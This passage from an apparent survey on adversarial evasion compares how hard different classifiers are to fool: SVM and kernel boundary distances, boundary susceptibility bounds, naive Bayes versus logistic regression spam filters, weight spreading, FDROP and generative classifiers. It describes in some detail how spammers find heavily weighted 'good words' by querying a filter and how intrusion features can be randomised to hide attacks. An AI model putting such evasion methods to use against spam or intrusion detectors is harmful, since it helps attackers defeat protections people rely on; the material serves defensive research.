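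| Support vector machine | Digits, test error | Digits, mean evasion cost | Photos, test error | Photos, mean evasion cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Quadratic | 1.0% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15.0% | 0.04 |
| RBF, wide kernel | 1.1% | 0.16 | 16.0% | 0.04 |
| RBF, narrow kernel | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

A curved boundary can lie far from the data, but ordinary training doesn't always find one that does. On the digits, every curved boundary was at least twice as far from the images as the flat one. The average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of the other class was 0.72, so a boundary halfway between each such pair would be at most 0.36 from the images on average. The narrow RBF kernel came close to that. On the photographs, the curved boundaries were more accurate than the flat one but hardly any further away. The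 quadratic classifier's boundary was an average of 0.03 from the images, although the theoretical maximum was around 0.87.

Curvature can also make a classifier easier to evade. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) studies the share of inputs that lie within a distance r of a differently labelled point. For a flat boundary and bell-shaped data, this share shrinks in proportion to r. For a boundary defined by a polynomial, it can stay large even when r is tiny, because the boundary can fold back and forth through the data. For example, if inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an attacker can move each by 0.01, a single label change in the middle is within reach of 2% of inputs. With 50 evenly spaced changes, every input is within reach of one.

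### Boundary susceptibility

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, used this share to describe evasion in general. They call it boundary susceptibility, B, and define it as the probability that an input lies within the attacker's reach of a point that the classifier labels differently.

Their theorem relates B to two kinds of excess error. Even the best possible classifier makes some mistakes when identical inputs can have different true labels, and its error rate is the baseline. Ordinary excess risk, E₀, is how far a classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs exceeds this baseline. Adversarial excess risk, Eᵣ, is how far its error rate exceeds the same baseline when an attacker may move every input by up to r. For every classifier and every distribution of data,

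½(E₀ + B) ≤ Eᵣ ≤ E₀ + B

The proof considers one input at a time. If the attacker can't move the input across the boundary, its label stays the same, and the input adds the same amount to both kinds of excess risk. If the attacker can move it across, they can always produce the wrong label, so the classifier always errs. Without an attacker, the best possible classifier would err at most half the time, so the excess at that input is between 1/2 and 1. Averaging over all inputs gives the theorem.

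The lower limit applies where inputs near the boundary are almost equally likely to belong to either class. Even the best classifier would be wrong about half the time there without an attack, so the attacker can only add errors on the other half of those inputs. If true labels are never ambiguous, the best classifier makes no errors before the attack, and every input within the attacker's reach becomes a new error.

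Suppose two classifiers both have an ordinary excess risk of 2%, and their boundary susceptibilities are 4% and 40%. The adversarial excess risk is between 3% and 6% for the first and between 21% and 42% for the second, so the first must be more robust. If the susceptibilities were 10% and 15%, the ranges would be 6% to 12% and 8.5% to 17%. Because these ranges overlap, the theorem would not determine which classifier is more robust.

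This is the best general argument for the geometric view. If two classifiers are equally accurate, a large difference in robustness must come from how much of the data lies near their boundaries. The theorem uses L2 distance, but the proof requires only that the attacker can leave the input unchanged, so the same inequality holds for other distances and for restricted attackers, such as an intruder who can't change the protocol. For a restricted attacker, B must count only the points that attacker can reach. Measuring B also doesn't require true labels, unlike the earlier exact formulas, which count only inputs the classifier gets right.

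Zhang and colleagues ran a simulation in which the same learning method produced boundaries with very different susceptibility. They fitted smooth curves to 400 examples with a single feature, and chose the amount of smoothing either for ordinary accuracy or for accuracy under attack. Boundary susceptibility rose steeply with attack size when they chose for ordinary accuracy, but stayed much lower, with only modestly more ordinary errors, when they chose for accuracy under attack. They also proved that this trade-off is sometimes unavoidable. For some attack sizes, a learner's ordinary error and its error under attack can't both fall at their fastest possible rates as the amount of data grows.

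### Kernel machines against neural networks

In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test of whether one family of classifiers draws safer boundaries than another. They compared kernel machines with fully connected and convolutional neural networks, mostly on small greyscale images of clothing (FashionMNIST), handwritten Japanese characters (KMNIST) and digits (QMNIST). They chose each model for its accuracy on unaltered images, then attacked it directly with full knowledge of the model, changing the images in repeated small steps that followed the slope of its error.

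They report that kernel machines kept up to 40 percentage points more accuracy than ordinarily trained networks when sorting images into ten classes, and up to 70 points more when sorting them into two. The 70-point gap came from separating T-shirts from bags at an L-infinity budget of 20/255, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

The table gives robust accuracy in percent for some of the ten-class models. Kernel ridge regression, kernel logistic regression and the support vector machine (SVM) are kernel machines that penalise training errors differently. LeNet is a small convolutional network, and WideResNet is a much larger one.

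| Classifier | Clothing, unaltered | Clothing, 8/255 | Clothing, 20/255 | Characters, unaltered | Characters, 8/255 | Characters, 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Laplacian kernel | 88.2 | 73.0 | 48.2 | 92.3 | 85.1 | 62.6 |
| Ridge regression, Laplacian kernel | 90.3 | 66.3 | 30.4 | 92.6 | 86.7 | 69.5 |
| SVM, Laplacian kernel | 90.0 | 69.1 | 34.8 | 90.5 | 82.9 | 60.4 |
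| SVM, Gaussian kernel | 89.6 | 50.7 | 8.3 | 93.1 | 83.0 | 49.5 |
| LeNet | 90.5 | 26.9 | 0.2 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 57.6 |
| WideResNet | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 30.7 |

On clothing, the kernel machines win easily at both budgets. On the Japanese characters, the order depends on the budget. At 8/255, WideResNet beats every kernel machine in the table by at least eight points. At 20/255, WideResNet comes last, but LeNet still beats the Gaussian SVM. Kernel machines therefore have a large advantage in some cases but not all, even on simple images.

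Yadav and colleagues also estimated the smallest change needed to evade each model, using individual images that every model classified correctly. For the median Japanese character, the boundary of a kernel logistic regression was nearly twice as far away as those of two adversarially trained networks. This is direct evidence for the geometric view because it measures the distance itself, not just accuracy at a few perturbation limits.

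**Kernel and smoothness.** The Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖/σ), falls off with distance rather than squared distance, as the Gaussian (RBF) kernel does, so it has a sharp peak at each training example. Both belong to the Matérn family, in which a parameter ν sets how smooth the score is, from 1/2 for the Laplacian to infinity for the Gaussian. With the other settings fixed, raising ν reduced robust accuracy on three image datasets, including colour photographs of house numbers, but made little difference on images of clothing. Robustness depends on how far from the data the score crosses zero, and a smooth score can cross it close to the data.

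The length scale σ sets how far each training example's influence reaches. With the Laplacian kernel, shorter length scales generally lowered accuracy on unaltered images but raised it under strong attacks. With the Gaussian kernel, the effect varied by dataset. The benefit plausibly arises because, as σ shrinks, the nearest training example increasingly determines the label, which pushes the boundary towards the midpoint between examples of different classes. The narrow RBF kernel in Fawzi and colleagues' digit experiment fits this explanation.

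Yadav and colleagues cite a 2021 thesis which found that support vector machines with linear and Gaussian kernels were not robust. They attribute their own better results with the Gaussian kernel to careful tuning.

A kernel machine could also look robust because of gradient masking, in which an attack fails because it has no useful slope to follow. Yadav and colleagues checked for this by repeating the attacks with SPSA, which estimates the slope from the model's outputs alone. If the true slopes were misleading, SPSA should do more damage than the attack that follows them, but it did less. Ridge regression with a Laplacian kernel kept 79% accuracy on clothing at 8/255 under SPSA, compared with 66% under the slope-following attack. Only a random-feature approximation to the Laplacian kernel failed the check. Passing the check is evidence against gradient masking but not proof, because SPSA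 also follows an estimated slope, and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed for neural networks might make kernel machines look more robust than they are.

The results were more mixed on tabular data, where the attack had to keep each record valid. The comparison included a recursive feature machine, a kernel machine that also learns which combinations of features matter. The table shows percent accuracy before and after the attack, at the middle of three budgets.

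| Dataset | Neural network | Kernel ridge regression | Recursive feature machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | 94.8 → 38.1 | 92.6 → 36.8 | 95.2 → 56.4 |
| Bank marketing | 87.8 → 80.8 | 89.7 → 85.6 | 89.7 → 66.2 |
| Adult (census incomes) | 84.3 → 61.3 | 72.4 → 45.4 | 80.8 → 33.7 |

Yadav and colleagues describe Adult as the only dataset on which kernel machines were less robust, and they do not know why. Part of the gap existed before the attack, because kernel ridge regression started 12 points behind the network. At the smallest budget, the two lost almost the same amount, 21 and 20 points. The starting difference explains little of the recursive feature machine's gap, since it started less than four points behind the network and lost twice as much. The other two datasets do not clearly favor kernel machines either, because in each of them one of the two kernel machines did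 worse than the network at this budget. The bank result needs particular caution. About 88% of the customers in that dataset declined the bank's offer, so a classifier that nearly always predicts a refusal would be both accurate and very hard to evade.

### What a map of the boundary leaves out

The main objection to the geometric view is that it describes a trained model but doesn't explain why training produced that model. Saying that a classifier is easy to evade because its boundary is close to the data nearly repeats the definition of "easy to evade". Similarly, the linear formula converts weights into distances but doesn't explain why logistic regression and naive Bayes can learn different weights even though both can produce flat boundaries.

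In the kernel experiments, logistic regression with a Gaussian kernel kept 73.4% accuracy on Japanese characters at a budget of 40/255, while ridge regression with the same kernel kept 12.5%. Both models build their scores from the same kind of similarity, so the same boundary shapes were available to both. They differed in how training penalised errors and in their tuned settings, and one or both of these differences moved the boundary.

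Neural networks show the same thing. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured how far the boundary was from 100 photographs and how sharply it bent. For each photograph they found the nearest boundary point, then the nearest in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the network's design or accuracy did. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the photographs and flattened it. In the line-drawing example, however, the curved boundary was safer, so neither flatness nor curvature protects a classifier by itself.

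A defender of the geometric view can reply that a learner's training rule favours some boundaries over others, and that the favoured ones can be derived from theory. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, attempt this for models flexible enough to fit each training example independently. They approximate the score near each example by a linear function and limit the size of its slope and constant term. They prove that, under this limit, the classifier with the lowest training loss has a slope at each example that points along the example itself.

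Under a linear approximation, the smallest L2 change that evades a classifier is the score divided by the length of the slope. A slope of a given length produces the largest score at x when it points along x, so this direction makes evasion hardest. Walker and colleagues prove that a classifier with this alignment at its training examples requires the largest possible change to evade there, excluding trivial classifiers that barely respond to the input. They also changed recursive feature machines to encourage this alignment, which made them harder to evade on tabular data. The proof covers only the linear approximation at each training example, so the real boundary could bend closer, and new inputs may lie nearer to it than the training examples do.

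## The view that the spread of weight across features decides

Naive Bayes on word presence and logistic regression both compute a weighted sum, so they can represent the same decision boundaries. If a spam filter built with one is easier to evade than a filter built with the other, the cause must be the weights each learned.

One explanation is weight concentration, the degree to which a few features determine most of a classifier's score. As the linear distance formula showed, spreading the weight across features hinders an attacker who wants to make few changes, such as a spammer adding words, but can help one who is free to shift every feature slightly. *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* reports that a linear classifier becomes much harder to evade when the penalty on its weights suits the kind of attack.

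### Two ways to learn the same kind of weight

For a word that occurs in a share p of spam and a share q of legitimate email, the naive Bayes weight is the contribution of its presence minus that of its absence:

w = log(p/q) − log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) = log[p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))]

In naive Bayes, a word found in 20% of spam and 5% of legitimate email gets a weight of log 4.75, or about 1.56. The weight depends only on that word's own frequencies, so it stays the same whether the vocabulary contains no similar words or fifty.

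Logistic regression has no such formula for a single word. Training adjusts all the weights together to make the correct labels as probable as possible, and stops when, for every word j,

Σᵢ (yᵢ − sᵢ)xᵢⱼ = 0

Here yᵢ is 1 if message i is spam and 0 if not, sᵢ is the predicted probability of spam, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if the message contains word j and 0 if not. Among the training messages that contain word j, the predicted probabilities must therefore add up to the number that are spam. If the weights on other words already make these totals match, word j needs no weight. Training usually also penalises large weights. With a penalty on squared weights, the right-hand side becomes wⱼ/σ², and a smaller σ² pulls the weights closer to zero.

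If words were unrelated within each class, both methods would learn the same weights given enough data. In practice their weights differ because words are correlated, training data are limited, and the two methods restrain extreme weights differently.

### Half a million Hotmail messages

Lowd and Meek trained both filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled before May 2004, keeping 10,000 of them for tuning. They tested the filters on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first eight days of that month. Just under 290,000 features, including words and header properties, occurred often enough to use. With both filters set to block 10% of legitimate email, logistic regression missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes.

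To compare the weights, they rescaled each filter so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights total −1 is then enough to get half of the blocked spam through.

| Rescaled weight | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Most positive (spam) | 0.130 | 0.540 |
| Average positive | 0.045 | 0.020 |
| Average negative | −0.024 | −0.023 |
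| Most negative (legitimate) | −0.133 | −0.635 |

The average negative weight is almost the same in both models, but the most negative weight is nearly five times as large in logistic regression. A spammer who knew the weights would need at least eight words to reach −1 against naive Bayes, but might need only two against logistic regression.

Most spammers don't know the weights, so Lowd and Meek estimated how many words a spammer would need under different methods of choosing them. The "frequent" lists contain common words from a body of public text. The "ratio" lists rank words by how much more often they occur in that text than in a public archive of spam. The last two lists come from querying the filter.

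| Source of words | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression | Fewer words needed against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, Reuters news | 1,350 | 1,420 | naive Bayes |
| Frequent, written English | 1,920 | 2,110 | naive Bayes |
| Frequent, spoken English | 1,470 | 1,040 | logistic regression |
| Frequent, Usenet posts | 898 | 845 | logistic regression |
| Ratio, Reuters news | 112 | 735 | naive Bayes |
| Ratio, written English | 133 | 305 | naive Bayes |
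| Ratio, spoken English | 159 | 256 | naive Bayes |
| Ratio, Usenet posts | 257 | 149 | logistic regression |
| Queries, first good words found | 59 | 20 | logistic regression |
| Queries, best good words found | 29 | 9 | logistic regression |

Without queries, naive Bayes was easier to defeat with five of the eight lists. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam to both filters, probably because spammers were already padding their messages with random words.

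Naive Bayes does badly against the ratio lists because the lists rank words nearly the same way its formula does. A spammer can approximate the weights in naive Bayes by counting words in public text. The weights in logistic regression are harder to guess because they depend on how words occur together in the training messages.

When the attacker could query the filter, logistic regression was about three times easier to evade than naive Bayes. The first list of good words comes from the method described earlier. The second method also compares good words with spam words of different strengths to find the good words with the most weight, which takes many more queries. Even with the first method, evading logistic regression took fewer words (20) than evading naive Bayes did with the second (29).

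A stronger penalty on the weights made logistic regression harder to evade, but it was still easier to evade than naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek strengthened the penalty by cutting σ² from 0.1 to 0.01, each attack on logistic regression needed 60% to 100% more words. They expected an even stronger penalty to reduce accuracy on ordinary email.

They also simulated a spammer who adds up to 100 words to each message, drawn at random from a list of 1,000 found by querying the filter. With the kind of list that takes fewer queries to build, the amount of spam blocked fell by 63% for naive Bayes and 99.8% for logistic regression. With the kind that takes more queries, it fell by 87% and 99.9%. Retraining on 5,000 messages altered in this way returned both filters to roughly their original performance.

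These results support the weight-concentration view when an attacker can find the heavy features. But part of the gap may exist because logistic regression blocked more spam to begin with. If many of the extra messages it blocked were borderline, they would have lowered the median score and made the rescaled weights look larger.

*Adversarial Learning*, by Lowd and Meek, shows how close an attacker who sees only labels can get to the easiest possible attack. If features are continuous and the difficulty of changing each one is proportional to the size of the change, the attacker can test features one at a time to find the one with the most weight relative to its difficulty, and needs to change only that one. For features that are either present or absent, the paper gives a procedure that starts from an accepted message, undoes unnecessary changes, and replaces two changes with one wherever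 the message still passes. The resulting message has at most twice the minimum number of changes.

### When double counting helps and when it hurts

Naive Bayes double-counts correlated words, which can make it harder or easier to evade, depending on whether those words point towards spam or legitimate email.

Suppose spam and legitimate email are equally common, and code each word as +1 if present and −1 if absent. A word found in 82% of spam and 18% of legitimate email has a naive Bayes weight of about 1.5, and one found in 88% of spam and 12% of legitimate email has a weight of about 2. The classifier multiplies each word's code by its weight, adds the results, and labels the email spam if the total is positive. Removing a word changes the total by twice its weight, because its code goes from +1 to −1.

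A spam message contains three words that always appeared together in the training data, each with a weight of 1.5, and an independent word with a weight of 2. Naive Bayes counts the evidence from the three words three times. In logistic regression, they contribute 1.5 in total, which a light penalty on squared weights splits into three weights of 0.5.

| | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
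| Original score | 3 × 1.5 + 2 = 6.5 | 3 × 0.5 + 2 = 3.5 |
| Independent word removed | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| One duplicate also removed | −0.5 | −1.5 |

The spammer needs one change to evade logistic regression and two to evade naive Bayes. Naive Bayes overstates the evidence, so the spammer has more of it to remove. This protection works only if the spammer has to change the duplicates one by one. If the three features all came from one header line that the spammer could delete, a single edit would lower the naive Bayes score from 6.5 to −2.5.

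Now suppose the duplicates are good words, each with a naive Bayes weight of −1.5, and the message contains one spam word with a weight of 4 and none of the good words. The absence of the good words also counts as evidence of spam.

| | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 4 + 3 × 1.5 = 8.5 | 4 + 3 × 0.5 = 5.5 |
| All three good words added | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Spam word removed instead | 0.5 | −2.5 |

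Adding all three good words gets the message past naive Bayes but not logistic regression. The three words repeat one piece of evidence, and naive Bayes counts it in full each time. If the spammer can disguise the spam word instead, the order reverses again, because that alone evades logistic regression, while evading naive Bayes also requires adding one good word. Which filter is easier to evade can therefore depend on whether the attacker adds words or removes them.

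### Measuring and evening out the weights

Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, proposed spreading a linear classifier's weights as evenly as possible, so that an attacker has to change more features. But the classifier may then rely too little on its most informative features, which can reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs.

They measured evenness by sorting the weights from largest to smallest, ignoring signs, and calculating F(k), the share of the total weight held by the k largest. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, turned this into a single number for a classifier with n features:

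E = (2/(n − 1)) × [n − (F(1) + F(2) + … + F(n))]

E is 1 when all the weights are equal in size and 0 when one feature carries all the weight. In the first duplicate example, E is 0.92 for naive Bayes and 0.57 for logistic regression, and naive Bayes is harder to evade. In the second, naive Bayes again has the more even weights, at 0.71 compared with 0.36, but it is easier to evade by adding words. E doesn't depend on the signs of the weights or on which features an attacker can change, so a higher value doesn't guarantee that a classifier is harder to evade.

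One of Kolcz and Teo's methods was to train several linear classifiers on the same messages, each with a different random subset of the features, and average their weights. When a strong feature is missing from a subset, training has to put more weight on weaker ones. The averaged model is still a single linear classifier, so it takes no longer to run.

Biggio and colleagues tested this method and bagging. They trained logistic regression and linear support vector machines on 20,000 emails from a 2007 collection, with 20,000 words as features, and tested them on the next 20,000 emails. Their simulated attacker knew every weight and could add or disguise the most useful words.

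Bagging raised the evenness of logistic regression from 0.31 to between 0.33 and 0.35, and of the support vector machine from 0.23 to between 0.25 and 0.27. It made both harder to evade in every configuration without reducing accuracy on unaltered email. Averaging over random feature subsets also made logistic regression slightly harder to evade, except when it combined only five models.

The support vector machine was an exception, because averaging over feature subsets never made it harder to evade, including in configurations where its weights became slightly more even. The increase in evenness was small, so this result doesn't refute the explanation, but it does show that E can rise without making a classifier harder to evade.

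To do the same damage to logistic regression, an attacker who knew the weights had to change fewer than 20 words, while one who knew less had to change more than 60. This fits the Hotmail results, in which concentrated weights were most harmful once the spammer could find the most heavily weighted words.

Reducing the number of features can have the opposite effect to averaging. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, point out that a spam filter with a smaller vocabulary may be just as accurate on ordinary email but take fewer word changes to evade. They therefore choose features using the sum of two terms, one for accuracy and one for the average number of changes needed to evade the resulting classifier. A designer who looks only at accuracy would discard redundant words without noticing that those words made evasion harder.

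### Preparing for the loss of the best features

*Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) presents FDROP, a training method that guards against over-reliance on a few features. It assumes that an adversary will delete up to K features from each input by setting them to zero, choosing the deletions that do the most harm.

The worst deletions for a linear classifier are easy to find. With labels y of +1 and −1, feature j contributes y × wⱼ × xⱼ to the score for the correct class, so the adversary deletes the K features that contribute most. Suppose two classifiers each give an input a score of 7, one with contributions of 4, 1, 1 and 1, and the other with 2, 2, 2 and 1. Deleting the largest contribution reduces the first classifier's score to 3 and the second's to 5.

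An ordinary support vector machine penalises any training example whose score in favour of the correct class is below 1. FDROP applies the penalty to the score that remains after the worst deletions, alongside the usual penalty on squared weights. Training minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ) + tᵢ)

where tᵢ is the sum of the K largest contributions for example i, and C sets how much errors matter relative to the size of the weights. The problem remains convex, so a standard solver can find the best weights. It also spreads reliance across the features actually present in each input, whereas E describes only the weights.

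Globerson and Roweis first tried an artificial problem with 20 features, one of which had a true weight of 5 and the others −2. As they deleted the strong feature from more of the test inputs, the support vector machine's error rose, while FDROP's stayed roughly constant. They then trained both classifiers on 12 pairs of easily confused handwritten digits, with 50 examples of each digit, and deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels from each test image. FDROP's error rose more slowly than the support vector machine's.

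On a public collection of emails described by 57 terms, FDROP made fewer errors than the support vector machine even when no terms were deleted, probably because the support vector machine had overfitted its 50 training examples. On a second collection, FDROP did better until about 20 of the 185 terms were deleted. Beyond that point, both classifiers did no better than always guessing the more common class.

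These experiments are weaker evidence about evasion than the term "adversary" might suggest. Globerson and Roweis deleted pixels at random in the digit tests and always deleted the same feature in the artificial problem. In neither case did they search for the deletions that would most harm the trained classifier. FDROP also trains only for deletion, so it doesn't prepare a classifier for a spammer who adds good words, which turns zeros into ones.

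### One extreme value in Gaussian naive Bayes

The influence of a feature in Gaussian naive Bayes depends on its value, so even a classifier with many equally informative features can end up relying on one of them. Take the earlier example of a feature that averages 0 in both classes, with standard deviations of 1 for benign traffic and 2 for malicious. Its contribution to the log-odds of malicious is

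−log 2 − x²/8 + x²/2 = 0.375x² − 0.69

At x = 10, the feature's contribution is about 37. The most benign value, x = 0, contributes −0.69, so it would take 54 other features at x = 0 to outweigh one at x = 10. Logistic regression on the same data would give the feature almost no weight, because its average is the same in both classes.

In this case, the extreme value makes the input look malicious. If benign traffic has the larger spread instead, the signs reverse, and an attacker who can push the feature to 10 gains 37 units of evidence for benign. Doubling the value to 20 roughly quadruples the gain, to about 150 units.

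If a feature hardly varies in malicious traffic, an attacker may not need to give it an extreme value to evade Gaussian naive Bayes. Suppose the feature has a mean of zero in both classes and a standard deviation of 0.1 in malicious traffic and 1 in benign traffic. Moving it from 0 to 1, an ordinary value for benign traffic, shifts the log-odds by 49.5 towards benign. A tool that sends every attack packet at the same interval could produce such a feature, and randomising the interval would then be enough to hide the attack. A high evasion rate for Gaussian naive Bayes may therefore come from one feature and be weak evidence about naive Bayes on word presence.

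### Does modelling the inputs help in itself?

Naive Bayes and logistic regression also differ in what they model. Naive Bayes is a generative classifier, which learns how probable each input is within each class and then compares the classes. Logistic regression is discriminative, so it learns only the probability of each class given the input. A discriminative classifier can ignore anything that doesn't help it separate the training examples, whereas a generative one has to account for the whole input and so might be harder to evade by changing a few details. A generative classifier could also reject an altered input that is improbable under every class.

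Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, tested this idea with "deep Bayes" classifiers, which drop the conditional independence assumption and use neural networks to model how each class produces images from a few hidden variables. They compared these with discriminative classifiers built from similar components on two tasks, recognising handwritten digits and telling photographs of aeroplanes from photographs of frogs. The second task used only two kinds of photograph because two of the generative models were less than 50% accurate on the full set of ten.

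The generative classifiers were generally harder to evade with attacks that followed the gradient of their scores. But at an L-infinity budget of 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the best of the four kept only 30% accuracy on digits and the worst 2%. On photographs, at a budget of 0.05, the four kept between 67% and 84% accuracy. Attacks that estimated the gradient from the classifiers' outputs and attacks transferred from substitute models did less damage than those that followed it directly, which is evidence against gradient masking.

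The range of results on digits shows that something besides modelling the inputs also mattered. The most robust model generated both the image and the label from the hidden variables alone. A discriminative classifier with a similar bottleneck also resisted a simple one-step attack relatively well, so some of the benefit may have come from forcing information through a few hidden variables. Li and colleagues warn that naive Bayes spam filters are known to be fragile, although they too model their inputs.

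Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues proved in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019) that even an almost perfect generative model can be easy to evade. In their example, nearly all class 0 inputs lie in a thin shell just outside a ball of radius 1, and a few lie inside the ball. Nearly all class 1 inputs lie in a distant shell, and a smaller share of them than of class 0 inputs lie inside the ball, so inputs inside the ball should get label 0.

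The model describes class 1 perfectly, but treats class 0 as spread evenly through the ball and the thin shell together. This treatment of class 0 is very nearly correct, because with many features almost all the volume of a ball is near its surface. For 1,000 features and a shell of thickness 0.1, the model puts only about 4 × 10⁻⁴² of class 0 inside the inner ball. If the share of class 1 inside the inner ball is even slightly larger, the model labels that region as class 1. An attacker can then evade the model by moving almost any class 0 input a distance of 0.1 or less into the inner ball. Rejecting improbable inputs doesn't help, because the model assigns the altered input a higher probability than the original.

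Training can also reward a generative model very little for labelling images correctly. With ten classes, ignoring the label lowers the log-likelihood per image by at most log 10, or about 2.3, while the log-likelihood of the image is in the thousands. Fetaya and colleagues found that their basic model classified only 57% of colour photographs correctly, though changes to its design and training raised this to between 83% and 84%. They then attacked the improved models with a search designed to fool both the classifier and a detector of improbable images. The attack succeeded on every photograph but on none of the handwritten digits.

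Later results have not settled the question in favour of generative classifiers:

- **Hybrid models:** *Causal Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) attached generative classifiers to the features of ordinary image networks. This substantially reduced the success of direct attacks without adversarial training.
- **Shifts in the data:** *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that generative classifiers did better than discriminative ones on five datasets where the test data differed from the training data. This fits the idea that they rely less on a few convenient features, but none of these tests involved an attacker searching for a weakness.
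- **The effect of noise:** *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) compared different generative classifiers. One based on a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, recognised sketches unusually well, but two other kinds did not. The benefit therefore probably came from training on noisy images, not from modelling the inputs as such.
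- **Overestimated gains:** *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how later tests found that earlier ones had overestimated the robustness gained from diffusion models. Their internal randomness makes them difficult to attack properly, which raises concerns about gradient masking.

Adversarial training is still the standard way to make image classifiers robust. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that all the competitive models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, depend on it.

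### Robustness to wrong probabilities

Some recent work on the robustness of naive Bayes concerns a different problem from evasion. In *Robustness quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2025) ask how wrong a classifier's estimated probabilities could be before its prediction for a fixed input would change. They explicitly distinguish this from resistance to altered features.

One version replaces each probability distribution p in the classifier with a mixture, (1 − ε)p + εp*, where p* can be any distribution. The robustness of a prediction is the smallest ε for which some choice of p* changes it. In experiments with artificial data, this number remained a good guide to which predictions were correct, even when the training set was small or differed from the test data. Standard measures of uncertainty became less reliable in those conditions.

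*Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) extended the method to other ways of varying the probabilities and tested it on 11 datasets. With one variant, naive Bayes was 82.2% accurate on the most robust 90% of its predictions and 93.1% accurate on the most robust 10%. Selecting predictions by the best uncertainty measures instead gave similar results.

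A prediction can be robust in this sense and still be easy to evade. Suppose malicious and benign inputs are equally common. Classifier A uses one feature, which is present in 99% of malicious inputs and 1% of benign ones. Classifier B uses five features, each present in 70% of malicious inputs and 30% of benign ones. Both classifiers label an input that has all of these features as malicious.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
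|---|---|---|
| Smallest ε that can change the prediction | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Features an attacker must change | 1 | 3 |

Classifier A's prediction tolerates larger errors in its probabilities because its one feature separates the classes well. For the same reason, an attacker who can remove that feature doesn't need to change anything else.

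## The view that model capacity decides

Naive Bayes on word presence and logistic regression can represent exactly the same boundaries, but most pairs of learners differ in the boundaries they can represent. Logistic regression can produce only flat boundaries, while a large neural network or a deep enough tree can produce almost any shape. Capacity, meaning how complicated a function a model family can represent, is therefore an obvious possible explanation for why some classifiers are easier to evade than others.

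Researchers who explain vulnerability to evasion by model capacity make different and sometimes conflicting claims. Some argue that simple models are fragile because they can't represent a boundary that stays well away from the data. Others argue that flexible models are fragile because they fit the noise in their training examples. Another argument is that neural networks behave almost like linear models after training, even though they could represent more complex functions.

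### Too simple to draw a safe boundary

The case against simple models assumes that resisting evasion takes a more complicated boundary than separating the training examples does. Suppose a classifier has two features, with benign examples at (0, 0) and (4, 0) and a malicious one at (2, 1). A horizontal line at height 0.5 separates them, but an attacker who can change each feature by slightly more than 0.5 can cross it. No straight line does better, because a line with both benign examples on one side also has their midpoint, (2, 0), on that side. But the L-infinity distance from the malicious example to each benign one is 2, so a boundary that bends around the malicious example can withstand any change smaller than 1.

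The second premise is that a simple family doesn't contain the bent boundary, so no training method can find it. This is certain for linear models, as the line-drawing example from Fawzi and colleagues also showed. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested whether neural networks can also have too little capacity. They trained networks to read handwritten digits, starting with a small one and repeatedly doubling the size. During training, they altered every image in the most damaging way a search could find, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest networks ended up giving every image the same label, although ordinary training could make them accurate on unaltered digits. Larger networks fitted the altered images increasingly well.

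Capacity was necessary for robustness in these experiments but not sufficient. With ordinary training, one of the larger networks classified 99.2% of unaltered digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a one-step attack. A network of the same design trained on altered images classified 89.3% correctly under a much stronger attack. Mądry and colleagues also report that "capacity alone helps", based on one-step attacks. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) also tested a stronger attack and concluded that widening a network brought no real robustness.

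*Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) goes further, arguing that spare capacity is a liability, and notes that the robust networks leave some of their capacity unused. But the digits may be a special case, because nearly all their pixels are black or white and a very simple operation protects such images.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyses that operation on artificial data. Every feature is +1 or −1. One class has a fixed pattern of signs, the other has the opposite pattern, and each feature matches its class's pattern with probability 1/2 + τ. If τ is 0.1, about 60% of features match and 40% don't. A linear classifier that subtracts the number of mismatches from the number of matches gets an average of 0.2 from each feature, so shifting every feature by slightly more than 0.2 flips the label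 of a typical input. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no linear classifier can keep its error low against changes larger than 3τ, which is 0.3 here.

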